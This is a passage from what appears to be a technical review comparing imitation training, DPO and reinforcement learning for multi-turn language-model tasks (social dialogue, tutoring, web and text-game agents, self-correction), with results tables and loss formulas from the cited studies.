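| Imitation of the best conversations | 10% | 14% |
| DPO at each step | 20% | 8% |
| Refit | 28% | 24% |
| Swift | 24% | 26% |

The reported standard errors correspond to only about 50 test conversations per dataset. Across both datasets, imitation of the best conversations got 12 of 100 right and DPO got 14, which is no real difference. Refit got 26 and Swift got 25, so weighting by reward seemed to help, whether or not it also made bad conversations less likely.

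Still, I would not conclude much about clarifying questions from this. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, and many conversations probably ended without a usable answer. GPT-4o also gave the untrained model's conversations the highest overall score on both datasets. Mukherjee and colleagues trained and tested the models on questions from the same datasets, so the results do not measure transfer either.

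The larger set of experiments used a scripted user who told the model to think harder, then asked for a final answer. Across six datasets, each tested with and without reasoning inside special tags, imitation of the best conversations was more accurate than DPO at each step in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in three. On ARC, a science question dataset, the imitation-trained model was right 79.7% of the time without the tags, against 62.8% for the DPO model. When the prompt asked for the tags, the untrained model used them in 75% of its ARC conversations, the imitation-trained model in 90% and the DPO model in 8%. DPO had apparently damaged the model's ability to follow this instruction, possibly through likelihood displacement.

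### A matched comparison in social dialogue

*SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a matched comparison over several turns. It uses SOTOPIA, a test in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. In one scenario, Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping, but Amara wants to spend the weekend in the city. GPT-4o rates how far each character achieved their goal, from 0 to 10, and how the conversation affected their relationship, from −5 to 5.

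The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4-turbo in 100 scenarios. The model then played 310 other scenarios, and GPT-4o picked out the turn where each unsuccessful conversation went wrong. The model tried again five times from just before that turn. If the best new conversation was better than the old one, the two formed a pair. In the old conversation from the camping example, Isabelle settles for a hotel near a park. In the better one, she agrees to the park but also proposes one easy night of camping.

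The imitation run trained on the better conversations. Ordinary DPO compared only the first turn that differed, and segment-level DPO compared a stretch of several turns, usually three, that GPT-4o had chosen as decisive. The loss for segments sums the differences in log-probability over all their turns:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+k}\left[h_\theta(y_t^c)-h_\theta(y_t^r)\right]\right)\right]$$

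The sum runs from the faulty turn $e$ to the end of the segment at turn $e+k$. The chosen and rejected segments have the same number of turns, which removes a normalising term from the derivation. Training collapsed when the rejected segment had three turns and the chosen one had one.

The table gives the average of all goal and relationship ratings, then the goal rating with each partner.

| Training after the first imitation stage | Average | Goal, with a copy of itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Goal, with GPT-4o-mini |
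|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| Imitation of the better conversations | 5.17 | 7.76 | 7.65 | 7.18 |
| DPO on one turn | 5.34 | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| Segment-level DPO | 5.63 | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |

Training the model to imitate the better conversations added almost nothing, while training it to prefer them to the worse ones helped. This fits the theory, because the model had written the better conversations itself, and a model can gain only a limited amount by imitating its own best attempts. The imitation run therefore doesn't show how much the model could have learned from a stronger model's demonstrations.

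However, those demonstrations did not work better as the chosen side of a preference pair. When Kong and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write the chosen conversations, these were rated higher than the model's own, but training on them produced a weaker model. Its goal rating against a copy of itself was 8.11, compared with 8.42 when the model had written the chosen conversations.

The results also bear on whether a model holds its position under pressure. After the first imitation stage, the model's goal rating with GPT-4o fell from 7.70 to 7.53, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the model becoming easier to persuade. One-turn DPO raised the rating to 7.80 and segment-level DPO to 8.13. Relationship ratings also rose, so the model did not reach its goals by threatening or deceiving its partner.

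A preference learned in one turn did not spread to later turns. The researchers tracked the probabilities of both segments during one-turn DPO and found that the gap between them grew almost entirely in the first turn, even though the later turns continued the same strategy. If the comparison had taught the model a general way to negotiate, one would expect at least some effect on those later turns.

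Length probably explains part of segment-level DPO's lead, since this method lengthened the model's turns from 39 words to 50, while one-turn DPO left them at about 40. But segment-level DPO still did best when the researchers stopped conversations after ten turns, which brought the total length close to that of other multi-turn methods.

The test scenarios did not overlap with those in training, and GPT-4o-mini was a new partner. Segment-level DPO improved the goal rating by 0.75 when the model talked to a copy of itself, 0.60 with GPT-4o and 0.35 with GPT-4o-mini. The first gain comes partly from having two trained speakers. Some of what the model learned carried over to new situations and a new partner, but the form of the task and the judge stayed the same. The experiment also used GPT-4o at almost every stage, from finding the faulty turns to rating the test conversations, and each result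 comes from a single test run.

### Tutoring and medical dialogue

A tutor faces a choice much like the one about clarifying questions, because giving the answer looks helpful at once and guiding the student helps later. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a mathematics lesson. One model predicted the chance that the student would answer correctly next, $y$, and GPT-4o rated the teaching, $r$, on a scale that they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each reply received the score

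$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5, and two replies formed a preference pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1.

The predicted chance of a correct student answer was 0.47 after imitation of human tutors, 0.47 after imitation of GPT-4o and 0.65 after DPO. On GPT-4o's original ten-point scale, the three models scored 4.73, 8.93 and 9.37 for their teaching. Imitating the human tutors lowered the score from 7.20 to 4.73, probably because the tutors wrote short replies that met few of the criteria.

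These figures overstate the case for preference-based training. The DPO model started from the one that had imitated GPT-4o, so it had an extra stage of training. Imitation training also used no information about which replies would lead to correct answers. A fair control would imitate the highest-scoring reply at each point. Most importantly, the same student model scored the training pairs and the test. A tutor could score well by exploiting that model's errors or asking easier questions, though Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching score partly to discourage this. They evaluated only the next reply in held-out lessons from the same collection, without real students, so the experiment shows only that scores improved on similar lessons.

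*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a study of tutors trained with reinforcement learning over many turns, guards against this problem. It uses a Qwen model as judge in training and a Gemini model in the test. The test also includes a simulated student that took no part in training, and measures aspects of teaching that the training reward left out. Comparing imitation and DPO under these conditions would give much better evidence of whether either had taught a model how to tutor.

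Results vary more across other tutoring experiments. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which DPO and two related losses moved models towards guiding students more consistently than imitation did, and the gains held up in longer dialogues. Longer dialogues do differ from training, but only mildly if the subject and the student's behaviour stay the same.

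*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) trains models to respond as students would. DPO was only slightly better than imitation overall, and slightly worse at reproducing students' errors. The researchers suggest that the preference pairs contained too few good examples, because the imitation-trained model wrote the candidates and was poor at making realistic errors. Imitation also trains directly for a simulated student's goal, which is to match what a real student would say, whereas a tutor can improve on its demonstrations.

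In medical dialogue, imitation seems to reach a limit early. *ATPO* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to imitate more conversations from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for longer, but the model barely improved. The paper argues that imitation mainly teaches the question-and-answer format and that generalisation has to come from reinforcement learning. The plateau supports part of that explanation, but it does not show that preference pairs would have done better, because the paper compared imitation with reinforcement learning on scored outcomes.

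Training on preference pairs can also teach a model little more than surface form. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of a 125-million-parameter model to prefer a larger model's replies to its own. Human judges found that the two better versions wrote grammatical, cohesive dialogues, but their replies were neither coherent nor appropriate to the conversation. The study did not include an imitation run, and a model this small may have been unable to do better under any method.

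### From coding help to reading comprehension

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a habit of asking useful questions carries over to another task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to help simulated users write documents, solve coding problems and answer mathematics questions. They scored each response by continuing the conversation for a few turns, rewarding success at the task and how well the model engaged the user, and penalising length.

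The researchers used the same scores to create training data for imitation and DPO. For imitation, they built conversations from the highest-scoring responses. For DPO, they paired higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones from the same turn. They then trained both models further on fresh conversations, using PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the scores directly, for the imitation-trained model and DPO on new pairs for the DPO model.

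| Training | Documents (similarity to target) | Code (% passing tests) | Maths (% correct) | Interactivity, average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37.3 |
| None, but prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 47.2 |
| Imitation | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 56.0 |
| DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 59.6 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 56.9 |
| DPO, then on-policy DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68.0 |

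DPO scored slightly higher than imitation on all three tasks, but imitation alone produced more than half of DPO's gain over the untrained model on each one. Even if the mathematics test used all 200 problems that the researchers selected, a two-point difference would amount to only four problems. PPO, which started from the imitation-trained model, scored higher than both DPO models on documents and code. On those two tasks, good demonstrations followed by practice with scored outcomes therefore did at least as well as comparisons.

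To test transfer, Wu and colleagues took the model trained with on-policy DPO on coding conversations and gave it questions from Abg-CoQA without further training. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. Its rate on clear questions also rose, from 9.6% to 27.7%.

Part of this change is a greater tendency to ask. But the odds of asking rose almost sixfold for ambiguous questions and less than fourfold for clear ones, so the model had also become better at telling them apart. It had learned this from requests for code and applied it to stories and articles, where the wording and the kind of ambiguity are quite different. This is better evidence that a procedure transferred than a higher score on new coding conversations would be. The model still separated the two kinds of question only roughly, and macro F1 rose only from 53.3 to 55.1.

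The transfer test left out the imitation-trained and PPO models. Both had learned from the same simulated conversations, so they might have transferred the habit of asking questions equally well. The result shows that preference-based training can teach a model something general about when to ask, but not that imitation can't.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with the help of the trained model, the untrained model, or the untrained model prompted to ask questions. Compared with the untrained model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the untrained model fell as conversations went on, while ratings of the trained model rose. Again, there was no imitation-trained model for comparison. One complaint was that the trained model asked people to repeat information they had already given.

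## Experiments on agents and sequential tasks

An agent is a model that acts in an environment, such as a shopping website or a text game, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. A program can often check whether the agent finished its task, so researchers can tell good attempts from bad ones without human raters. They can use these checks to build preference pairs or directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. The best-known evidence that imitation generalises worse comes from reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about training on preference pairs.

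### Pairs of whole attempts

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B in three environments. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld it does simple science experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household tasks, both described in text. The expert attempts used for training averaged about 5, 14 and 10 turns, respectively.

Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), first trains an agent to imitate the expert attempts. The agent then tries each training task once. If its score differs from the expert's, the two attempts become a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. The agent trains on these pairs with DPO and can then repeat the cycle. As in segment-level DPO, the loss sums the change in log-probability over several turns, but here the sum covers every action in an attempt, and the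 two attempts can differ in length. The sum excludes text from the environment. Each pair has a single label for the whole attempt, like the whole-conversation comparisons in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*.

Two of the environments have two sets of test tasks. "Seen" tasks are new examples of task types that appear in training, while "unseen" tasks differ from the training tasks in an important way. For example, an agent that has practised boiling water may have to boil lead. The table gives average scores out of 100.

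| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

On ScienceWorld, ETO outscored imitation by 6.4 points on seen tasks and 12.0 on unseen ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Adding the agent's own successes to the imitation data helped on seen tasks but hardly at all on unseen ones. On ALFWorld, however, ETO's lead was smaller on unseen tasks (5.2 points, or about seven of the 134 tasks) than on seen ones (8.6 points).

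The comparison is nearly matched, because the imitation agent was trained on the same expert attempts that ETO mostly used as the preferred attempts in its pairs. But ETO started from the imitation agent and trained it further, and Song, Yin and colleagues did not train the imitation agent on the expert attempts for the same extra time.

ETO's gains also depended on limiting the number of rounds and starting with imitation. More than two rounds made the agent worse on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and on ALFWorld it fell below imitation after the second round. The ETO paper attributes this to overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert attempts. When the agent had not first been trained by imitation, DPO on its own attempts lowered its WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5, whereas imitating its own successes raised it to 48.4. As in the pirate experiment, comparisons could help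 only once the agent was able to produce the right behaviour.

Comparing single actions worked badly too. The agent followed the expert up to some step and then chose an action, and the final score determined whether that action counted as good or bad. With the same training settings as ETO, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. Gentler settings raised it to 62.8, about the same as imitation. Song, Yin and colleagues suspect that the final score is a poor measure of a single action because later actions also affect it.

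### A second run of the comparison

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, trained the same Llama model again with both imitation and ETO. Their ScienceWorld results reverse the pattern:

| | Original, seen | Original, unseen | Second run, seen | Second run, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 67.4 | 53.0 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| ETO | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
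| Gain | 6.4 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 5.1 |

ETO beat imitation in both runs, but in the second run its gain was more than twice as large on seen tasks as on unseen ones. The imitation scores on seen tasks also differ by more than ten points between the runs, so training settings can matter as much as the method. The two runs are good evidence that training on failed attempts as well as expert ones helps, but weak evidence that it helps most in new situations.

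Shi and colleagues also proposed a new loss, DMPO, which they expected to reduce compounding errors. The usual derivation of DPO contains a normalising term that depends on the situation. Two responses to one prompt share this term, so it cancels, but two attempts at a task soon lead to different situations. DMPO instead penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. The normalising term is then the same everywhere, and it cancels once the loss adjusts for the length of each attempt. In the final loss, the action at step $t$ of an attempt with $T$ actions, counting from zero, has the weight

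$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\left(1-\gamma^{T-t}\right)}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With four actions and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07. Early actions therefore count most, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero only the first one counts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is an approximation for language agents, whose situation includes everything that has happened so far.

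DMPO scored 72.4 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, 3.9 points above ETO, and 61.7 on unseen tasks, only 0.6 points above ETO.

The quality of the failed attempts mattered more. The imitation-trained agents often repeated an action or wrote meaningless words. When Shi and colleagues used these attempts as the rejected side, ordinary DPO scored only 57.6 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, 1.6 points above imitation. Such pairs mostly contrast sensible actions with nonsense, so they can teach the agent little about how to run an experiment. DPO's score also fell quickly as the rejected attempts got longer, while DMPO's did not. A long rejected attempt adds many terms to the DPO sum and can dominate the comparison.

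### When the rule changes

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested a more demanding kind of transfer, in which the prompt states a different rule from the one in training. This is the study people most often cite for the general claim that imitation memorises, but it compares imitation with reinforcement learning from a checked outcome and includes no training on preference pairs.

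The first task is a card game. The model sees four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, but in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13. The second task is to navigate real streets by following written directions. The model trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and then has to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

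A program called a verifier checks each answer and returns a score and a short message. The model's next prompt contains all its earlier answers and the verifier's messages, so it can revise a wrong equation or navigation turn. Chu and colleagues took one imitation-trained checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further with either more imitation or PPO on the verifier's scores, using equal computation. The table gives the percentage of card games solved, or of individual navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rule.

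| Task | Starting checkpoint | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The gap in navigation accuracy is larger over a whole route. If errors were independent, a model that got 91.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route without a mistake about 43% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting checkpoint. Forgetting how to navigate would not by itself explain the fall to 1.3%, because guessing among the permitted actions should score higher. The model had probably kept answering with compass directions.

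Reinforcement learning also did better when the images changed and the rule stayed the same. On cards of the other colour, it raised the share of games solved from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more imitation lowered it to 13.7%. Training on New York routes with reinforcement learning raised the score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while imitation lowered it to 11.1%.

These gains depended on both the starting point and the verifier. Reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the first imitation stage, because the untrained model wrote long, rambling answers that the verifier couldn't score. It also failed to restore performance under the new rule when imitation had gone on too long. In the text card game, performance under the new rule rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. Much of the benefit in that game therefore came from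 practice at revising answers, which an ordinary preference pair doesn't provide.

### Fixed instructions and missing reasoning

Each training prompt in these experiments contained the same rule, so a model could predict every answer without using the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this explains imitation's failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In training, the Sokoban commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt gave them new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

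A Qwen model trained to imitate correct moves solved 98% of the original Sokoban puzzles but none when the commands were renamed. Lin and colleagues then built a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but no longer followed the list of commands in the prompt.

The researchers gave the four commands new random names in every training example so that the model would have to use the list. They also tried adding written reasoning before each answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the Qwen model solved. The hardest puzzles had a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

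| Training | Original commands | Numbers as commands | Prompt asks for numbers, game accepts old words | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of moves | 98 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| Imitation of moves, varied names | 91 | 89 | 0 | 9 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 100 | 80 | 3 | 28 |
| Imitation with reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 0 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 0 | 10 |

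Varying the names fixed the failure with new commands but did not help with harder puzzles, where reasoning did. In the card game, imitation of answers alone solved 6% of games when the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues had used. Varying the rule during training raised this only to 7%, because the model had never trained with numbers above 10. Adding reasoning instead raised it to 86%, and combining reasoning with varied rules raised it to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning.

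Ignoring the instruction doesn't explain every case. On cards, the Qwen model's score fell from 61% to 23% when the value of face cards changed from 10 to 5. It had not simply kept the old rule, because it solved only 1% of games when the prompt stated the new value but the program still used the old one. A Llama model solved 68% of games in that same test, close to its 71% under the original rule.

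The reasoning also came from reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3 8B, on each task with rewards, then kept its correct solutions as demonstrations. Reinforcement learning helped find a good procedure, and imitation was then enough to teach it. This is evidence against the idea that the imitation loss can only teach wording, but it doesn't show that imitation could work without reinforcement learning somewhere in the process.

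Lin and colleagues' claim that imitation matches or beats reinforcement learning is less secure. In Sokoban, the Llama model was rewarded for matching an expert's next move, not for solving the puzzle, and it reached only 43% on the original puzzles after this training. They also report no reinforcement learning run with varied command names. On card games with five cards instead of four, Llama did better with reinforcement learning (37%) than with the best imitation run (23%).

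No one has tested how DPO handles renamed commands in this setting. If both moves in a pair use the old names, the names should cancel out under the log-linear model. DPO should then reinforce the old names less than imitation does, but it should not teach the model to read the new ones. The result with renamed answer tags in *Metis-SPECS* fits that prediction.

### Which examples the reward ignores

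Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, based on which training examples each method uses. They studied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. Like Swift, the reward-weighted method of Mukherjee and colleagues, GRPO standardises the rewards for each question and uses them as training weights.

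Suppose a model being trained with GRPO answers a question eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect on GRPO training, whereas imitation still trains on it.

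Lu and colleagues tested whether the hard questions do harm by sorting training images into three groups, according to how many of eight answers were right, and training by imitation on each group separately. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on only the hard images gained 7.1 points on ordinary photographs but lost 14.1 points on artistic pictures of the same objects. When trained on images of medium difficulty, it gained 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 points on the artistic pictures.

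They then compared full training runs on four tests with unfamiliar images. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6 after ordinary imitation, 59.5 after GRPO, and 61.1 after imitation without the hard examples. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the image classification data, but they produced much larger gradients than the others, so they had a disproportionate influence on the model.

Results varied around the averages, and GRPO still did better with the 3-billion-parameter model on both tests of locating an object in an image. All the classification and location tasks need only one answer, and the tests change the images rather than the rules. Hard examples could explain part of imitation's disadvantage in image tasks, but Lu and colleagues provide no evidence about agents.

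Their explanation suggests a difference between GRPO and preference pairs. ETO drops a training task if the agent and the expert both succeed, but keeps tasks on which the agent always fails, using the expert's attempt as the preferred one. If hard examples damage generalisation, this form of preference training would still have the problem.

The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning thus depends heavily on the demonstrations. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that it depends on how long imitation training runs and how capable the model is before it.

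### Moving to another environment

Agents trained by reinforcement learning often transfer poorly as well. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The agents coped well with a change in difficulty within an environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

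Training in one environment helped little in the others. Averaged over the five training runs, the 7-billion-parameter model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3 points in the other four. Training in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. One reason may be that BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at each step and WebShop doesn't. More generally, Xi and colleagues link transfer to how similar the environments are in the knowledge they require and in what the agent sees and can do.

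*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that the choice of training environment also matters. Richer information about the current state and more complex planning were both important for transfer. Neither study compares reinforcement learning with imitation, but an agent that learns to shop through rewards and then does worse in a different game has not learned a general procedure for acting.

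### Learning to correct a mistake

In self-correction, a multi-turn procedure, the model should change its first answer if it is wrong and keep it if it is right. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied this with Gemini models in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. After the model attempted a mathematics problem, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found, without indicating whether the answer was wrong.

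The researchers built imitation data in two ways. One kept conversations in which the model had corrected itself. The other paired a wrong answer with a separate correct answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were correct, so that the model would learn not to change correct answers. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
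|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitation of successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, with right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitation of joined answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, with right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitating only successful corrections taught the model to change its answers, but not when to do so. Adding examples so that the training data covered both answers that needed changing and answers that didn't should have taught it the difference, but the model mostly learned to leave its answers alone, which Kumar and colleagues call "behaviour collapse". In the run with joined answers, it changed no wrong answers to right ones and no right answers to wrong ones.

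The second cause was covariate shift. As training on joined answers progressed, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own. The coding experiments had a similar result. Imitation raised the success rate at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the imitation-trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

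On-policy training removes the distribution shift but doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns, both attempts improved, but the second attempt's gain over the first did not. A model can get the same reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, so the reward alone doesn't favour learning to correct.

SCoRe makes that strategy less attractive in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would write. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

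$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If $\alpha$ is 2, for example, the reward for the second attempt is 3 for correcting a mistake, 1 for repeating a right answer, and $-2$ for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The gain in accuracy from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. Replacing reinforcement learning in the second stage with imitation of successful corrections also reduced the gain to 2.2 points, and lowered the accuracy of the second attempt from 64.4% to 58.4%.

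Most of SCoRe's advantage in mathematics came from better first attempts. Its final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than that of the imitation run that was better at self-correction, but self-correction accounts for only 2.6 of those points, or 13 problems. The coding result is stronger evidence that the model learned to correct itself. Kumar and colleagues did not test preference pairs. Training on pairs built from another model's first attempts would involve the same distribution shift as imitation. Even with pairs built from the model's own first attempts, training would have to reward correction more than a good first answer.

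### On-policy data or negative examples

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in using the model's own answers and in training against wrong ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the two with four training methods:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a fixed dataset | Imitation | SimPO |
| Answers from the model in training | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

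SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. The chosen responses were the answers used for imitation, and the rejected ones were wrong answers from another model. In 1–0 REINFORCE, the model keeps generating answers and trains only on the correct ones, which amounts to repeated imitation.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and measured how much it forgot on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, 1–0 REINFORCE preserved old skills as GRPO did, while SimPO lost more of them, as imitation did. The advantage therefore came from on-policy data rather than from training on wrong answers. This contradicts a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues, who had credited the wrong answers.

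Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model. They measured the distance between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the method. For the language models, it explained 71%.

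A model's own correct answers are close to what it already does. Suppose it gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, one correct wording 30% of the time and another correct wording 10% of the time. Training only on its correct answers leads towards a 75–25 split between the two wordings. Demonstrations that always use the rarer wording change the model more, although they are no more correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed demonstrations for the image task that changed the model as little as possible, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

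A model could keep all its old skills and still fail to apply a new one when the rules change, for example when the commands in Sokoban get new names. Forgetting old skills and failing to apply new ones may still be related, since a model that stays close to its starting point is more likely to keep using its instructions. Lin and colleagues found some support for this. Adding a penalty to imitation training for moving away from the original model helped with new command names, but less than varying the names did.

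The SimPO result also appears to conflict with the experiments on Olmo 3, where imitation of new responses lowered general benchmark scores, while DPO on off-policy pairs mostly preserved or raised them. DPO's reference model may explain the difference, because SimPO has nothing to keep the trained model close to the starting model. The Olmo 3 pairs also covered many general tasks, whereas the SimPO run used only science questions. Shenfeld and colleagues tested neither DPO nor preference pairs made from the model's own answers, so their experiment does not rule out that negative examples help in those cases.

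## When imitation teaches a procedure and when only surface form

Imitation got its reputation for copying style without substance in 2023, when developers tried to reproduce ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, including about 50,000 multi-turn conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

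Imitation training made a Llama model's answers look like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT responded with a list, the Llama model did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. A second ChatGPT answer also used a list 83% of the time. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

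Training with the same loss worked better on different demonstrations. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual knowledge. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 20% to 27%, while training on the broad mix of ChatGPT output lowered it to 15%. ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The form of the answers may explain part of the difference, since only an exact match counts as correct and the broad mix was largely conversational.

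These results concern facts more than procedures. A model can't learn who sang every song from a few thousand answers, but learning to ask a question when a request is ambiguous requires no new facts. The researchers also didn't train any models on preferences, so the study can't show that preference training would have done better.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar view of training. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it only which formats to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough. They trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate 1,000 carefully chosen responses, and people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.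 But crowd workers had also liked the inaccurate copies of ChatGPT, so this result is better evidence about the form of the model's answers than about their accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues' test on conversations is more relevant to multi-turn tasks. All 1,000 training examples were single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. The researchers then added 30 multi-turn dialogues, retrained the model and started ten conversations from the same prompts. This time it failed on 1 of 46 turns. The sample is small and the researchers graded it themselves, but the improvement suggests that imitation needs very few examples to bring out conversational skills that a model already has from pretraining.

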